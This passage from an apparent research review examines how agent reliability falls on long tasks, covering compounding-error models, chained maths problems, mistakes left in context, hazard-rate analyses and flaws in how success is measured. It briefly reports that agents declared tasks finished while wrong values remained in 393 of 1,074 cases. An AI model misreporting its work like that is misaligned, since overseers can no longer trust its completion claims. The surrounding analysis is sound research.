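Nobody has fitted $c$ to data in that paper, so the values here, $q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.02$, are only illustrative.

| Steps | Chance of a perfect run | Expected mistakes if $p$ stays constant | Expected mistakes if each one adds 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 1.00 | 3.12 |

If one mistake ruins the task, an agent succeeds equally often whether or not its mistakes lead to more, because the extra mistakes come only after the first. Covariate shift therefore lowers the success rate only on tasks where the agent could otherwise have recovered. To detect covariate shift, researchers have to score individual steps or use tasks that an agent can still finish after a mistake.

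The independent model also shows how much an agent could gain without learning to recover. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the length at which success drops to a chosen rate $s$:

$$T = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of about 69 steps. Raising $p$ to 0.995 doubles that to 138. Practice that halves the rate of first mistakes can therefore double the length of task an agent completes half the time, even if it doesn't change what the agent does after a mistake.

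### Chained maths problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, tested the independent model on school maths problems joined into chains. In one chain, the answer to the first problem, a babysitter's pay, sets the price of a wallet in the second, and the second answer becomes the number of pages in a letter in the third. The language model receives all the problems in one prompt, so these are not agent tasks. The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the correct final answer.

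| Problems in the chain | Independent prediction | Starting model | Practice on single problems | Practice on chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 82.8% | 83.2% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 9.8% |

The starting model did far worse on two problems than independence predicts, but covariate shift can't be the main reason. A wrong first answer nearly always makes the final answer wrong, whatever the model does next, so the model must have been failing on the second problem even when it had the first one right. If it solved the first problem as often as it did when given one alone, it solved the second only about 42 percent of the time after getting the first right.

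Motwani and colleagues think long chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Feeding one answer into the next problem may also produce more awkward numbers than the original problem had. Reliability also falls and then partly recovers along the chain. Dividing each success rate by the one before gives roughly 57 percent for the third problem, 33 for the fourth and 53 for the fifth.

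Training on single problems barely improved success on chains, while starting with single problems and moving on to longer chains helped a lot. Both models trained on their own output with the same kind of reward, so on-policy training wasn't enough without practice at tasks of the right length. But starting directly with chains of five, for the same amount of computation, left success on those chains at 1.5 percent, below where it began. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to the small number of attempts that earned a reward, which also held back bug-fixing agents without demonstrations.

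### Mistakes left in the context

Sinha and colleagues looked for covariate shift by scoring each step separately. They gave the model a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. An update counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

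Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

Even when the history was entirely correct, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more mistakes in the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse with more errors in it. Since the amount of history stayed the same and only its contents changed, this shows directly that a model's apparent mistakes can cause more mistakes.

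The effect depends on each step being hard enough to get wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a written counter, whereas the running total in Sinha and colleagues' work broke down. The counter only requires adding one, while the total requires a lookup and adding a two-digit number.

Models also tend to repeat the particular mistakes in their context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) showed seven open-weight models wrong answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions, then tested them on those questions. More than 75 percent of the models' wrong choices matched one of the answers shown. Some matches would happen by chance, but if a four-option question were shown with one wrong answer, only about a third of wrong choices would match it by chance.

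Letting the model reason before it answers seemed to remove the problem in the running-total task. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in their context. They also found that the models' reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models with thinking switched off, while asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. The improvement may therefore come less from reinforcement learning than from the models not using their earlier answers.

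Reasoning protects models less when the earlier work concerns the same problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) showed reasoning models a failed attempt and asked them to try again. Their new solutions stayed closer to the failed one, often with structurally similar errors, even when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect. Performance fell most for small open-weight models, but frontier models also got somewhat worse. An agent debugging a program is usually in this position, because its failed edits concern the bug it is still trying to fix.

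An agent's mistakes also change its environment, and deleting them from the history doesn't undo that. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of errors left in the history from the effect of errors left in the environment. In their main experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, using tools to find each entry. They stopped 319 runs in which the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from each state with one of four histories, and were scored on the share of the next few unfinished entries they got right.

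| History given to the model | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original, plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten so that the agent appears to have entered the correct value | 44% |

Rewriting the history to hide the mistake lowered the score by six points, though it should have raised the score if seeing the mistake caused most of the harm. The score probably fell because the rewritten history showed the wrong entry as correct, which made the model less likely to fix it. That entry was itself scored in 272 of the 319 states, so leaving it uncorrected could explain much of the loss.

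This doesn't contradict the running-total experiment, where nothing outside the history needed repair. Seeing a mistake may pull an agent towards another one, but the agent also needs to know about the mistake to correct it. Agents may often have such mistakes to correct. In the runs from which Pakhomov and colleagues took their states, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of them the grid held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered. None of these experiments compares a cloned agent with one that practised, so it's unclear which kind of training makes the pull towards further mistakes stronger.

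### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured their length by how long people take to do them. He used results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, given that it hasn't failed yet. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

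$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. This is the independent-step model with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on 50 percent of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25 percent of two-hour tasks.

The model also predicts that an agent can do tasks only about 0.32 times as long if it must succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 50. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best language model at the time, METR estimated 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He suggested that the agents failed because long tasks have many parts that must all go right and the agents seldom recovered from earlier mistakes. He compared the curves by eye and called the evidence only suggestive.

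He changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the hazard change during a task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the scale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ at around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With $k = 0.6$, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 35 percent of two-hour tasks, compared with 25 percent under a constant hazard.

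A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall hazard fall with task length even when the hazard on each task is constant. A falling hazard is therefore not conclusive evidence against compounding error, which should make an agent more likely to fail as it goes on. Suppose the agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. Lengthening the tasks from zero to 10 minutes cuts success by 28 percent, but lengthening them from 100 to 110 minutes cuts it by only 7 percent, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at 100 minutes. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

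Zhao (2026) proved a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, assuming that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. If the curve for all tasks together has a shape of $k = 0.6$, the hazard within each task could have any $k$ of 0.6 or more, so it could be falling, constant or rising. One run per task is not enough to distinguish these cases, however many tasks are run.

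Repeated runs can help test whether the hazard is constant within a task. If each task has its own constant hazard, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 30-minute tasks as often as it succeeds once on 60-minute tasks, because the total hazard is the same. If the hazard rises within a task, the single 60-minute run is riskier, because it includes the more dangerous second half. Two successes at 30 minutes would then be as common as one success at, say, 45 minutes. For a Weibull survival curve $S$ with shape $k$, the chance of two successes at length $t$ is $S(2^{1/k}t)$.

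Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the first data release, runs carried out at different times suggested a rising hazard. In the second release, the main analysis suggested a rising hazard for 9 of the 10 strongest models, but separate analyses of tasks with measured human times and tasks with estimated ones did not suggest it for any of them.

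The rising hazard fits compounding error, but calculating it requires assuming that a 30-minute task is as hard as the first 30 minutes of a one-hour task, and METR's data can't show whether that is true. If longer tasks are harder from the start, the same calculation gives a $k$ above 1 even if mistakes never compound.

Repeated runs also show how much task difficulty matters. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts were independent. Random slips that were equally likely at every step would produce more mixed results. Agents seem to fail many tasks for the same reason each time, like the household agent that kept choosing the same wrong action when researchers let it choose again.

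### Runs that go well or derail

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and called independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". They think runs more often go either well or very badly, for reasons nobody can yet predict reliably.

Their clearest example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into an unproductive loop and rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly connected to the context filling up. Differences in task difficulty can't easily explain why some runs succeeded and others failed, because the agents were repeating the same job.

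Such loops match the agent in the theory section that never recovers, and the quadratic bound assumes that the rest of the run is lost. But a split between good and bad runs is also consistent with a constant hazard, since an agent with the same small chance of derailing at every step and no chance of recovery would have some runs that go well throughout and others that collapse. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether small mistakes made a derailment more likely.

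Two other studies in the survey come closer to that. One found signs of trouble in coding agents' runs before they failed, so the chance of failing wasn't the same at every step. Another found that failures in bug fixing cluster after the agent has located the right code. Chen and colleagues treat both as departures from independent compounding. The first could mean that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, or just that the agent was struggling with a bug it could never have fixed. The second may only mean that repairing code is harder than finding it.

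### Comparing agents at the same length

Plotting success against the number of turns an agent took is especially misleading, because failure can make a run longer. Suppose every task needs 10 turns, and the agent finishes 70 percent of them in 10 turns but gets stuck on the rest until it reaches a 100-turn limit. The plot would show perfect success at 10 turns and none at 100, although all the tasks were equally long. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes software agents that reread files and repeat failed tool calls in long sessions. T1, the terminal agent, spent hundreds of turns on some tasks it never solved.

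Using human time avoids this problem, since the agent's behaviour can't change it. But a task that takes a person four hours may require knowledge or planning that 60 four-minute tasks in a row would not. Albayaydh and colleagues cite METR's finding that the models of early 2025 succeeded on nearly all tasks under four minutes and fewer than 10 percent of those over four hours. That drop reflects both length and difficulty.

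Even with tasks of equal difficulty, a widening gap in success rates between a cloned agent and one that practised would not establish covariate shift, because independent failures can also produce one. The gap can then shrink on very long tasks. If the cloned agent fails on 1 percent of steps and the other on 0.5 percent, and neither ever recovers, the gap is about 24 points at 100 steps but 7.5 at 500, because by then both agents fail most of the time.

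The maths chains show how much the choice of measure matters. Compared with the starting model, the one that practised on chains was 3 points better on single problems, 23 on chains of two, 16 on chains of three and 6 on chains of five. On chains of five, though, it succeeded 2.8 times as often. A fairer measure is the success rate per problem that would produce each result if problems were independent, $S^{1/T}$:

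| Problems in the chain | Starting model | After practice on chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 86% |
| 2 | 59% | 76% |
| 3 | 59% | 71% |
| 4 | 51% | 66% |
| 5 | 51% | 63% |

By this measure, the advantage appears with chains of two problems and doesn't grow with longer ones. Practice apparently taught the model to use one answer in the next problem. Neither is a cloned model, so this comparison can't settle whether cloning gets worse as tasks get longer.

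In the agent studies, neither T1's gain from reinforcement learning nor the gain from short expert takeovers was largest on the benchmark with the longest tasks. This doesn't settle the question either, because the benchmarks differ in much more than task length.

A better test could use workflows like those in the computer-use study, which join short tasks of known difficulty. Researchers would give the cloned agent and the practising agent the same workflows of one, two and three parts, several times each, and score each part according to the values the agent had at that point. They would then start both agents on the third part, once after two correct parts and once with the same mistake in the history. If covariate shift explains the gap, the mistake should lower the cloned agent's score more than the practising agent's. If the cloned agent scores lower even after two correct parts, and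 the mistake lowers both agents' scores equally, the gap comes from something else.
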